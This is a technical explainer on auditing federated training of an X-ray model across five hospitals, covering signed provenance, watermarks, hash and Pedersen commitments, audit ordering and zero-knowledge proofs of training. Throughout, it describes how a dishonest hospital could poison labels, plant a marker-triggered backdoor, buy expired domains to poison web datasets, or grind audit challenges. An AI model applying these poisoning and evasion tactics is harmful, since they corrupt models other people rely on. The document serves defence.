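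Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate, and if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. Organisations that take data or models from others should also consider requiring a formal certificate that these contain no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier can give it honestly without having looked very hard, which makes it a much weaker assurance.

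The agencies give special attention to data from the web, which matters if a hospital adds public X-rays to its archive. Many large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the images stay on other people's websites. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images. According to the guidance, someone could buy enough expired domains to poison many of these datasets for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. To guard against this, the curator can publish a hash of each image with its address, and users can discard any download that does not match. The hash does not help if the image was already bad when the curator listed it.

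Most of this advice assumes that the organisation training the model can inspect the data and the records. In federated learning, hospital E supplies the data, keeps the database and runs the check before training. If the check fails, only E knows. The guidance briefly mentions federated learning as a way to protect privacy and recommends multi-party computation for training, but it does not explain how one partner could confirm that another followed the rest of the advice. To confirm this, the hospitals would need to give an outside auditor access to each site or use a technical proof that ties the records to the updates.

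### Tying data to the physical world

If the records started inside the scanner, nobody at the hospital could change the image before the first signature. Balan and colleagues describe signing cameras that can keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip, which makes it more likely that a signed picture came from that device. Researchers have proposed the same for microphones, but had to simulate the signing because no such microphone was on sale. Balan and colleagues do not report field measurements of how well in-device signing resists attack. The method is also limited because a signing camera will sign a photograph of a printed fake.

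Data can also be compared with something the partner cannot control. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 or 60 cycles per second, and the exact frequency drifts as demand across the grid changes. Sound and video recordings can pick up these fluctuations, so investigators can date a recording by comparing it with a log of the grid's frequency. This method does not work for a single X-ray, which is neither sound nor video.

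Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use the grid less directly. A trusted network of servers records the mains frequency in each region. To mark an image, a participant combines the time, the place and the identity of the local server into a short string and hashes it with a secret key. A neural network then embeds the result in the image as an invisible watermark. To check the image, the servers look up the claimed time and place, repeat the calculation with their copy of the key and compare the result with the watermark.

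The researchers tested 64-bit watermarks on ordinary colour photographs. A forger without the key would have one chance in $2^{64}$ of guessing a watermark. The marked photographs scored 0.99 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The researchers replaced a tenth of a set of 1,000 marked photographs and, in another test, added 100 unmarked ones. The system found every changed or added photograph and raised no false alarms. Training on marked images lowered accuracy on a standard picture-recognition task from 83.8 to 83.6 per cent.

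These results are little evidence of how well the method would detect fraud by a dishonest hospital, because the 100 added photographs had no watermark, whereas E has its own key and can watermark any image. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid watermark shows only that someone with the key vouched for the time and place. The watermark does not depend on what is in the picture, so a forger could also copy one from a leaked image to a false one. It also does not contain the measured frequency, only a reference to the server that recorded it, which the paper calls a "soft link".

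Damage to the image can also make the check fail, because the check, as Liu and colleagues describe it, requires an exact match. After heavy compression, the system recovered 96.8 per cent of the bits, so about two in 64 were wrong on average. Their error-correcting code cannot repair errors in the watermark itself because the code is part of the string that is hashed. A recent removal attack reduced the share of correct bits to 43 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

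The team did not test X-rays. The network hides much of the watermark in areas of fine texture, where people are unlikely to notice it in a photograph, but a radiologist reading a chest X-ray may be looking for details in that texture.

### What a signature is worth when the signer lies

The main objection to provenance records is that a signature shows who vouches for the data, not whether the data is true. According to the official guidance, Content Credentials cannot by themselves establish that content is "true". If an archive has a full set of valid records, the hospitals can tell that it has not been altered since signing, but they can trust that the data is authentic only as far as they trust the people and machines that signed.

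Signed records can still discourage false claims if the contract makes each hospital responsible for what it signs. Hospital C could not then blame an unknown contractor for its artificial X-rays. Balan and colleagues similarly suggest that participants in federated learning have less incentive to manipulate their data if they commit to it publicly. Neither they nor the agencies measure this effect, and like other penalties it would probably deter a cost-cutting partner more than a saboteur. A hospital can also claim that someone stole its key, so the contract should require partners to report a lost or stolen key promptly and hold them responsible for anything signed with it before the report.

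Signed records also contain specific claims that an auditor can check against other evidence, as the guidance recommends. If C says one scanner took 3,000 X-rays in March, the scanner's maintenance log, the appointment book and the insurers' bills should agree. C could falsify its own log and appointment book, but it does not control the insurers' records. Without the signed record, C could change its story after learning what the auditor had found.

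An auditor with lawful access to patients' charts can similarly compare X-ray labels with the diagnoses recorded there. If E has relabelled 250 of its 5,000 X-rays as healthy, a random sample of 100 has about a 0.6 per cent chance of missing every false label. If E has relabelled only 50, the chance rises to about 36 per cent, so the auditor would do better to have software compare all 5,000. Some mismatches will be honest mistakes, and a chart can be wrong too, but neither would easily explain a cluster of mismatches on X-rays with a metal marker in the corner.

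E could avoid even this check by placing a real marker beside healthy patients before taking their X-rays. The scanner's signatures, the labels and the charts would then all be accurate, but the model could still learn that a marker means healthy lungs.

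## Cryptographic commitments to data and updates

An auditor who compares hospital E's labels with its patients' charts needs to know that E has not replaced its archive since training. The other hospitals cannot keep a copy because they are not allowed to see the images. Instead, E can publish a commitment, a short value that ties E to one archive without revealing any of it. If E later shows an auditor a different archive, it will not match the published value.

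### Binding and hiding

*PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data markets, describes the usual form of a commitment scheme. To commit to a message $m$, a partner picks a random number $s$ and publishes $c = \mathrm{Commit}(m; s)$. To open the commitment, the partner reveals $m$ and $s$, so anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with $c$.

The scheme is *binding* if the partner cannot feasibly find a different message that opens the same $c$, which protects the other hospitals from E. It is *hiding* if nobody can feasibly learn anything about $m$ from $c$, which protects E's patients from the other hospitals. An ordinary hash is binding but often not hiding.

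Suppose hospital C publishes the hash of one line from its register, containing a date of birth, a sex and one of 1,000 diagnosis codes. A century has about 36,500 dates, so there are about 73 million possible lines. A computer that hashes ten million lines a second can try them all and find the match in about seven seconds.

Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warn that a computer can now reverse the hash of a Social Security number in seconds by the same method. In a complaint against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, the agency alleged that the company had sent Facebook hashed email addresses and that Facebook could reverse the hashes to learn who was seeking counselling.

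The remedy is to hash each record together with its own long random number, called a salt:

$$c = H(s \,\|\, m)$$

The symbol $\|$ denotes concatenation. An attacker would have to guess both the record and its 256-bit salt, which has $2^{256}$ possible values. The hospital keeps each salt secret until it opens the corresponding record. If all records shared a salt, opening one record would expose the rest to guessing.

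*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing federated learning, also puts a tag in front of the salt to distinguish commitments to data from commitments to gradients. It converts each record to a fixed format before hashing it, because otherwise an honest hospital could fail a check for saving the same X-ray in a different file format.

An unsalted hash can reveal a sample's label even if it hides the data, because an X-ray has too many possible pixel values to guess but few possible labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes hashing each sample's identifier, label and file hashes together, without a salt. Anyone who knew the identifier and file hashes could find the label by trying each possible one. Revealing the label might not matter for some sound recordings, but it would if the label were a diagnosis.

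### A Merkle tree by hand

A hospital can use a Merkle tree to combine thousands of commitments into one value and publish only that value. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that turns two numbers $x$ and $y$ into the remainder when $3x + 7y$ is divided by 97. The toy hash offers no security, but the tree works in the same way. Suppose hospital D has four records, with salted commitments 17, 42, 63 and 88.

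1. D combines 17 and 42. The sum is 51 + 294 = 345, which leaves 54.
2. It combines 63 and 88. The sum is 189 + 616 = 805, which leaves 29.
3. It combines 54 and 29. The sum is 162 + 203 = 365, which leaves 74.

D signs and publishes 74, the root, along with the number of records.

```
          74
        /    \
      54      29
     /  \    /  \
   17   42  63   88
```

If D then changes the label in the third record, that record's commitment changes, say from 63 to 20. Combining 20 with 88 gives 94 instead of 29, and the root becomes 44.

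To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, D reveals that record and its salt, plus the numbers 88 and 54. The auditor calculates 63 from the record and salt, combines it with 88 to get 29, and combines 54 with 29 to get 74. The auditor never sees the other three records, but does see 88, the fourth record's commitment. Without a salt in that commitment, the auditor could test guesses at the fourth record against 88.

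A membership proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A million records need 20 levels, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is 640 bytes, while a list of all the hashes would be 32 megabytes. Doubling the number of records adds 32 bytes to the proof.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies Merkle trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It puts a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record, since both would produce the same hash.

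### Proving that a record is absent

A patient who withdraws consent may want evidence that their X-ray has left the archive. The hospital can provide this evidence if it sorts the tree's leaves by patient code. Each leaf then holds a code and a salted commitment to the rest of the record. Suppose the codes are 1012, 1187, 1530 and 1904, and the patient's code is 1300. The hospital gives membership proofs for the second and third leaves, 1187 and 1530. Because these leaves are adjacent, a correctly sorted tree cannot contain 1300.

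The proof reveals two other patients' codes, so the codes should be random numbers with no meaning outside the hospital. The proof works only if all the leaves are sorted. A dishonest hospital could put 1300 after 1904, and an auditor who saw only the middle two leaves would miss it.

A prefix tree avoids this problem by using a code's binary digits as directions, 0 for left and 1 for right. Each code then has only one possible place, and the hospital can show that this place is empty. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft internet standard, stores commitments to values that belong to users in a prefix tree because the tree is easy to search.

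Even a correct absence proof shows only that the exact code is absent. The hospital could have kept the same X-ray under a different code or trained on files it never registered.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address unregistered files by having the trainer commit to each batch as the model trains on it. The commitments form a signed, append-only chain, and a verifier can ask whether a particular sample was in any batch. A verifier who has the training data can use the method to expose both undeclared data and a false claim that the trainer left a sample out. One who has only the final model can expose only undeclared data. The hospitals cannot see each other's data, so they are closer to the second situation.

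### Commitments that can be added

Hashes do not help with checking a sum. If five hospitals hash their updates, nobody can combine the hashes into a hash of the total. Pedersen commitments make this possible:

$$C = g^{m} h^{s}$$

Here $m$ is the value, $s$ is a random number, and $g$ and $h$ are public numbers. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values:

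$$g^{m_1}h^{s_1} \cdot g^{m_2}h^{s_2} = g^{m_1+m_2}\,h^{s_1+s_2}$$

As a small example, suppose the prime is 23, $g = 4$ and $h = 9$. Hospital A commits to 3 with the random number 5, which gives 6. Hospital B commits to 4 with the random number 2, which gives 13. The product of the two commitments is 78, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Committing to the sum of the two values, 7, with the sum of the two random numbers, also 7, gives the same result.

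In the round worked through earlier, the hospitals' weighted contributions to one parameter were 0.208, 0.135, 0.100, 0.048 and 0.030. They can multiply these by 1,000 and publish Pedersen commitments to 208, 135, 100, 48 and 30. The aggregator then announces the total, 521, and the total of the random numbers, which it can also obtain through secure aggregation. Anyone can multiply the five commitments and check that the two totals open the product, without seeing any individual contribution. If the aggregator leaves out hospital D and announces 473, the check fails.

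Real updates contain millions of parameters, so a vector version of the commitment, $C = h^{s}\prod_i g_i^{m_i}$, covers all of them in one value and can be added in the same way. The check shows only that the aggregator added up what the hospitals committed to. If E commits to −7,820 instead of 30, the total will include −7,820.

Pedersen commitments hide the committed value perfectly. If $h = g^x$ for some unknown $x$, then $C = g^{m+xs}$. For every other possible value $m'$, some random number $s'$ makes $m' + xs'$ equal to $m + xs$, so the commitment fits every value equally well, and no amount of computing power can reveal the right one. Binding is weaker, because anyone who learned $x$ could calculate $s'$ and open the commitment to any value. The hospitals therefore have to choose $h$ so that nobody knows $x$. A large quantum computer could calculate $x$, which would break the binding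 but not the hiding.

### Polynomial commitments

Zero-knowledge proof systems often turn a computation into equations between polynomials, so they need a way to commit to a polynomial. *ZKPROV* (2025), which proves where a language model's training data came from, uses a scheme known as KZG after its inventors, Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. The hospital uses its numbers as the coefficients $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ of a polynomial $f(X)$. A setup step picks a secret number $\alpha$, publishes $g^{\alpha^i}$ for each power $i$ and destroys $\alpha$. The commitment is

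$$C = \prod_i \left(g^{\alpha^i}\right)^{f_i} = g^{f(\alpha)}$$

This is a single value however many coefficients there are. The hospital can also prove what the polynomial equals at any point without revealing the coefficients. Take $f(X) = 2 + 3X + X^2$, which equals 30 at $X = 4$. If that is right, $f(X) - 30$ must divide exactly by $X - 4$, and it does:

$$X^2 + 3X - 28 = (X - 4)(X + 7)$$

The hospital sends a commitment to the quotient, $X + 7$. The verifier then uses an operation called a pairing to check that the multiplication holds at the hidden point $\alpha$. If the hospital had claimed 31, the division would have left a remainder and no polynomial would have passed the check.

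Anyone who kept $\alpha$ could forge proofs. The five hospitals could generate $\alpha$ jointly, which keeps it secret as long as one of them destroys its share. The formula also contains no random number, so someone could test guesses about a short record, as with an unsalted hash. Adding random terms to the polynomial prevents this.

| Commitment | Suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes in a Merkle tree | Replay audits | The hospital opens only the records that the sampled steps used |
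| Pedersen | Sums of updates | The product of the commitments is a commitment to the total |
| Polynomial | Zero-knowledge proofs | One short value supports short proofs about a long list of numbers |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) puts each example's source and licence into the leaves of a Merkle tree and uses a Pedersen or polynomial commitment for totals, such as the number of examples with each label. The trainer can prove in zero knowledge that the examples it used are in the tree, without revealing which ones they are.

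Hashing every parameter of a large model at every training step takes time, so Liu and Sharma multiply each matrix of parameters by a fixed matrix that shrinks it, and hash the smaller result. Different models can share a result, so this commitment is less binding than a hash of the full model. They prove that any change that leaves the result the same must alter many parameters, and they rely on occasional replay to catch such changes. Their fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or copy the behaviour of a disguised program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and it gives much less assurance than the assumptions behind an ordinary hash.

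### Commit first, then draw the challenge

A commitment is useful only if the partner makes it before learning what would be convenient to commit to. The hospitals should therefore work in this order:

1. Each hospital registers the root of its dataset.
2. The consortium fixes the training rules, including the software version, the size of the training step, the number of passes and the order of the batches.
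3. In each round, every hospital commits to its update.
4. Someone draws the random challenge that selects which steps to audit.

If E knows the batch order before it registers its dataset, it can arrange the archive so that the relabelled X-rays appear near the end of training, when little clean data will follow to weaken the backdoor. The hospitals can prevent this by choosing the batch order at random after all five roots have been registered.

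If E can register its dataset after sending updates, it can adapt its poisoned images to each version of the model, or send any update it likes and then look for data that could have produced it. If the rules are not fixed before the updates arrive, hospital B can make one pass over its data and argue afterwards that one pass was enough.

A dishonest participant gains most from learning early which training steps will be audited. If an audit covers 10 of 1,000 steps, a hospital that knows which 10 can compute those honestly and cheat on the other 990 with no risk of detection. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), an early proposal from Germany's federal information-security office, makes this point.

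Drawing the challenge after the commitments is still not enough if a partner can influence the draw. It might seem fair to calculate the challenge from the commitments themselves, since nobody can change them later. But suppose E has cheated on 100 of the 1,000 steps. A random choice of 10 steps misses all of them about 35 per cent of the time. E can change one salt, calculate the new challenge and repeat until it finds a harmless one, which takes about three attempts on average. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a related system for checking outsourced training, therefore add a random value that becomes public only after the trainer has posted its commitments:

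$$\rho_{\text{audit}} = H(\text{"audit"} \,\|\, \text{model root} \,\|\, \text{checkpoint root} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{later}})$$

The checkpoint root covers the saved versions of the model from which an auditor can re-run parts of the training. The later value, $\rho_{\text{later}}$, can come from a public service that publishes random numbers at fixed times.

A hospital might also commit to an honest update and send the aggregator a different one. In OPFL, a committee of computers checks every update against its commitment inside MPC and passes that same update on for aggregation, so the hospital cannot substitute another. Only the sampled updates go through replay, which takes more computation.

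The hospitals should also commit before they see each other's updates, because the attacker in Boudou and colleagues' work gained its extra power by watching the others and reacting. Each commitment should include the hospital's name and the round number. Otherwise E could copy A's commitment, wait for A to open it and then present A's update as its own.

Finally, the contract has to treat a refusal to open a commitment as a failed audit. Otherwise, a hospital could avoid any penalty by claiming a disk failure whenever it is challenged on a false step.

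### Corrected labels and withdrawn consent

Hospital D corrected forty wrong labels after registration, so its data would fail a strict comparison with its original root. To allow honest corrections, each hospital can publish a new root with a version number, the previous root, the reason for the change and the first round in which the new version applies. The hospital then labels each update with the version it trained on. All five hospitals need to see the same sequence of roots, or Hospital E could show different histories to different partners.

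D can prove that it changed only those forty labels. Its 10,000 images form a tree with 14 levels. For each corrected label, D reveals the old and new commitments and the 14 neighbouring hashes. The auditor checks the old commitment against the old root, then substitutes the new commitment and uses the same hashes to calculate an updated root. After forty steps, the result should equal the new root that D published. The hashes for all forty labels come to about 18 kilobytes. An auditor with access to the charts can then look at just these forty images and judge whether the changes were corrections.

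Adding images is even simpler. Laurie and colleagues describe a consistency proof, which shows that a larger tree begins with exactly the records of a smaller one. When a tree grows from four records to seven, the proof is a single hash. If hospital B expanded its archive from 25,000 images to 30,000, the proof would contain at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

This works only when new records go at the end, but a tree sorted by patient code needs them inserted in the middle. The IETF draft combines the two designs by keeping the records in a searchable prefix tree and adding each new root of that tree, with a timestamp, to the end of a second tree.

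Old versions must stay on record. If E trains on relabelled X-rays and later corrects the labels, an auditor checking the earlier round can still demand the archive E used in that round.

This causes a conflict if the patient withdraws consent, because the hospital may have to delete the image. It can publish a new root and prove that the patient's code is absent, but the model has already trained on the image, and the old root still includes a commitment to it. The European Data Protection Board's final guidelines on blockchains, adopted in July 2026, address a similar problem, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). The board still counts a salted hash as personal data. But if a controller used a perfectly hiding commitment and deletes both the data and the random number, nobody can reverse the remaining commitment or link it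 to a person.

Pedersen commitments meet that condition, but salted hashes do not strictly meet it. European hospitals could use a Pedersen commitment for each record and build the usual Merkle tree over the commitments.

Once the image is deleted, nobody can replay a training step that used it. The consortium could limit this problem by auditing each round soon after it ends. An outside auditor should also confirm that the patients asked for deletion, because E could invent withdrawals to delete its poisoned images just after a challenge selects them.

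### Data poisoned before registration

If E relabels 250 X-rays and then registers its archive, the commitment is still valid. Each false label has a membership proof of 13 hashes, just like the labels E left unchanged. Of the four claims, a dataset root supports only the claim that the data is unaltered, and only from registration onward. Berghoff warns that his method shows which data the trainer used but does not establish that the data is free of manipulation. Su and colleagues likewise leave data poisoning outside the scope of OPFL.

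Committing to data earlier leaves less opportunity to change it undetected. *Poisoned Acoustics* builds its hash tree after the software has extracted features from the recordings, so it would not detect a label that someone changed before that stage. The hospitals could instead commit to each image and label as soon as the radiologist signs them.

A commitment also does not show that an update came from the registered data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which commits to datasets and model parameters with hashes, notes that this establishes the integrity of the records but not that the training was correct. Hospital E could register a clean archive, train on a poisoned copy and commit to the resulting update, and both commitments would still verify. To detect this, the other hospitals need a proof of the computation or a way to repeat it.

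## Zero-knowledge proofs that training was done correctly

A proof of training shows that the committed update follows from the committed archive, so it would expose a hospital that registers a clean archive but trains on a poisoned copy. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the other hospitals can check it without learning anything more about the images.

Suppose hospital E starts a round with the parameters $w_0$, trains on its archive $D$ by the agreed procedure $P$ and ends with the parameters $w_T$. The others hold commitments to $D$, $w_0$ and $w_T$. E proves that it knows values that satisfy

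$$C_D = \mathrm{Commit}(D; s_D), \quad C_0 = \mathrm{Commit}(w_0; s_0), \quad C_T = \mathrm{Commit}(w_T; s_T), \quad w_T = \mathrm{Train}_P(w_0, D)$$

Here $s_D$, $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the random numbers used in the commitments, and $P$ is the set of training rules that the consortium fixed in advance.

A proof system for this statement needs three properties:

- *Completeness*: a hospital that trained as agreed can always produce a proof that the others accept.
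- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a dishonest hospital has only a negligible chance of convincing the others.
- *Zero knowledge*: the others learn only that the statement is true. Cryptographers establish this by describing how someone without the archive, who knew the verifier's random questions in advance, could write out an exchange that looks like a real one. Since anyone could have made up such an exchange, it contains no information about the images.

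E must prove that it *knows* these values. A perfectly hiding commitment fits every possible archive, so proving only that a suitable archive exists would not show that E has one. The zero-knowledge property covers only the proof, so an update that the aggregator can see may still leak information about the images.

A valid proof shows two of the four claims about a contribution, namely that the update was computed correctly and that the archive has not changed since registration. It does not show that the data is authentic or harmless, so E could falsify labels before registration, train on them correctly and still produce a valid proof.

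### One training step in whole numbers

Training software uses floating-point numbers, which it rounds after every operation. Most proof systems use whole numbers and take remainders after division by a large prime $p$. The hospital therefore multiplies each number by a fixed scale and drops any remaining fraction. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systems to prove that a neural network was trained correctly, uses a scale of 65,536, so a parameter of 0.52 becomes 34,078. A negative number such as −5 becomes $p - 5$.

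Multiplication needs an extra step to restore the scale. With a scale of 100, a parameter of 0.52 becomes 52, a gradient of 0.34 becomes 34 and a step size of 0.10 becomes 10. The step size times the gradient is 340, but this product has a scale of 10,000. The hospital therefore divides it by 100 and gets 3, with a remainder of 40. The new parameter is 52 − 3 = 49, or 0.49, while exact arithmetic would give 0.486.

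The verifier cannot see these numbers, so hospital B proves that they satisfy equations, known as constraints. Here the constraint is $340 = 100q + r$, with $r$ between 0 and 99. Without the limit on $r$, B could claim that $q = 0$ and $r = 340$. The equation would hold, but the parameter would stay at 52, as if B had never trained.

For a single layer with weights $W$, a batch of images $X$ and labels $Y$, a whole training step with squared error comes down to three equations:

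$$Z = XW, \qquad G = Z - Y, \qquad W' = W - \eta X^{\top} G$$

The first equation calculates the predictions, the second the errors and the third the new weights. A deeper network repeats the first equation for each layer and then carries the errors back through the layers. Most of the work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications of single numbers, and a separate constraint for each would make the proof enormous.

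### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum by asking a few random questions. Suppose the hospital claims that $Z = XW$, where

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a simple formula that gives its entries:

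$$\tilde X(i,j) = 1 + 2i + j, \qquad \tilde W(i,j) = 5 + 2i + j, \qquad \tilde Z(i,j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij$$

For example, $\tilde Z(1,0)$ is 43, the bottom-left entry of $Z$. But the formulas also give values at points outside the matrix, such as row 2 and column 3. If the product is correct, then for every $i$ and $j$

$$\tilde Z(i,j) = \tilde X(i,0)\,\tilde W(0,j) + \tilde X(i,1)\,\tilde W(1,j)$$

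The check runs as follows, in ordinary whole numbers for simplicity.

1. The verifier picks a random point, say $i = 2$ and $j = 3$. The hospital answers that $\tilde Z(2,3) = 100$.
2. The hospital sends the polynomial $g(b) = \tilde X(2,b)\,\tilde W(b,3) = (5+b)(8+2b) = 40 + 18b + 2b^2$.
3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say $b = 5$, and calculates $g(5) = 180$.
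5. The hospital opens its polynomial commitments at the matching points and shows that $\tilde X(2,5) = 10$ and $\tilde W(5,3) = 18$. Their product is 180, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the hospital claims that the bottom-right entry of $Z$ is 51. Then $\tilde Z(2,3)$ becomes 106, and the hospital needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. The true $g$ gives 100, so the hospital has to send a different one. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values of $b$. Real systems draw $b$ from about $2^{255}$ numbers, so the verifier is extremely unlikely to pick one of those two.

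For larger matrices, the formulas use the binary digits of the row and column numbers, and the protocol takes one round per digit, so a matrix product that sums over 1,024 terms needs ten rounds. The hospital still has to process the whole matrices, but this takes a few million operations instead of a billion. In the last step, the hospital has to open the commitment to its images at a point it could not predict, which connects the calculation to the registered data. In a zero-knowledge version, the hospital also masks the polynomials and proves facts about the opened values without revealing them.

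The hospital can do this without a live verifier by hashing everything it has sent so far and using the result as the next random question. This is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The same method was unsafe for choosing which training steps to audit because E could keep retrying, but here E would need infeasibly many attempts. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *zkLLMPoT* that each sumcheck in their system would accept a false claim with probability below $2^{-248}$.

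### Lookups for everything that is not multiplication

Neural networks also contain operations that are awkward to write as sums and products. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One solution is a public table of every valid input-output pair. The hospital then proves that each pair it used is in the table.

Take a table for inputs from −2 to 2, with the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10, and combines each pair into the input plus ten times the output, which gives −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. If the hospital used (−1, 0) once and (2, 2) twice, its own list is −1, 22 and 22. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, and the hospital proves that two sums of fractions are equal:

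$$\frac{1}{3-1} + \frac{1}{3+22} + \frac{1}{3+22} \;=\; \frac{1}{3-1} + \frac{2}{3+22}$$

The left side has one fraction for each pair the hospital used. The right side has one fraction for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the hospital used that entry. If the hospital had turned −1 into 1, its list would contain 9 and the left side would contain 1/12, which no table entry could match except by a very unlikely coincidence. Sumcheck can verify both sums.

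A single table for exponentials, which language models use heavily, would be enormous, so Liang and colleagues split each exponent into digits and use a small table for each digit. Since $e^{-37} = e^{-30} \times e^{-7}$, two tables of ten entries can replace one table of a hundred. The function that uses these exponentials still accounted for 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time in their main benchmarks. The large matrix products with the model's weights took only 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds.

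Sun and colleagues handle ReLU without a table by splitting each number into binary digits, one of which records whether the number is negative. The hospital proves that each digit $x$ is 0 or 1 by showing that $x(x-1) = 0$. The same sign digit determines which numbers become zero in the forward pass and which gradients become zero in the backward pass, so a dishonest hospital cannot treat the two passes differently.

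### From one step to a whole run

A training run has thousands of steps, and the hospital has to show that each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of this difficulty by using logistic regression, a single-layer classifier. Proving took just under ten minutes, after a data-dependent preparatory phase of about an hour.

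Zero-knowledge proofs of deep network training need a manageable way to prove thousands of steps. In Sun and colleagues' method, the prover commits to the inputs and outputs of every ReLU. This splits the training run into pieces that can be proved in any order, so the prover can stack matching pieces from different layers and steps and prove them together. For a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images, proving the layers one after another took 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within a step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps cut it to 0.84. Larger stacks did not reduce proving time further, because the GPU ran out of memory, but they made the proofs smaller and faster to check.

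However, in Sun and colleagues' protocol, the trainer commits to the data for each series of training steps after running them. The hospitals would also need proof that these batches came from the archive registered in advance. Otherwise, E could train on a poisoned copy, commit to that copy and still pass verification.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use recursion in a system called Kaizen. The proof for step $t$ establishes two facts:

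1. The parameters $w_t$ follow from $w_{t-1}$ by one correct training step on committed data.
2. A verifier would accept the previous proof, which covers everything up to $w_{t-1}$.

Checking Kaizen's latest proof checks the entire training run. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however many steps came before. The trainer does not have to decide the number of steps in advance.

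The hospital that makes the proof does most of the computation. Liang and colleagues put Kaizen's proving time at 882 seconds per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, trained in batches of 16. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 102 days.

In the X-ray consortium, hospital A has 40,000 images, or 2,500 batches of 16. With five passes per round, it would have to prove 12,500 steps, which would take almost 128 days. Hospital E would need 16 days for its 5,000 images and would then wait for A. The other hospitals could each check the result in a fraction of a second. If the trainer saved the parameters before each step, different machines could prove different steps at the same time. This would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

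Sun and colleagues' figures look far better. At 0.86 seconds per step and 64 images per batch, hospital A could prove a round in about 45 minutes, and each of the others could check it in about ten minutes. But their network has only fully connected layers, which suit images of 32 by 32 pixels, while image models such as VGG-11 mostly use convolutions. Kaizen also builds a recursive proof, which zkDL does not. The comparison therefore shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how long a proof takes, but not that zkDL could prove training on X-rays a thousand times faster.

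Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why proving is much slower than training. Graphics processors multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers quickly, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and multiplying these takes many smaller operations. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value and gradient, not just the parameters. Xia and colleagues cite a proof of one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model that used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handled one layer at a time.

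### Proving changes to a small adapter

Organisations that adapt an existing language model often leave its parameters unchanged and train a small add-on. A common kind, called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. If the large matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 for that matrix has 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many.

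LoRA makes a proof easier because the original model stays fixed, so the trainer can reuse the same commitment to it. But the proof still has to cover a forward and backward pass through the whole model at every training step. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs of a full LoRA step, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Xia and colleagues give its proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the training step itself. Proving a thousand steps would take about one and a half to three days.

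*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, published in October 2025, combines adapter proofs with the commitments to sources and licences described earlier. It proves that a released model was trained from a public starting model, by a declared procedure, on batches drawn from the committed dataset. The system supports AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, and merges the proofs for individual training steps into one proof for the whole run.

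According to the team's own measurements, each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so a thousand steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 200 milliseconds to verify. But Xia and colleagues found no report of the model's size, so the hospitals cannot tell how the proving time would grow for a model of their own.

The team also reports that using fixed-point numbers and approximating the nonlinear functions raised perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent, which means the model predicted text slightly less well. That may be acceptable for a chatbot. For X-rays, the hospitals would need to check whether the errors fall mainly on rare conditions, which an average could hide.

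Relying on adapter proofs also limits what the hospitals can verify. These proofs do not apply if the hospitals train an X-ray model from scratch. If they adapt a public model, the proof covers their changes, but that model could already contain a backdoor.

### Proving the result instead of the training

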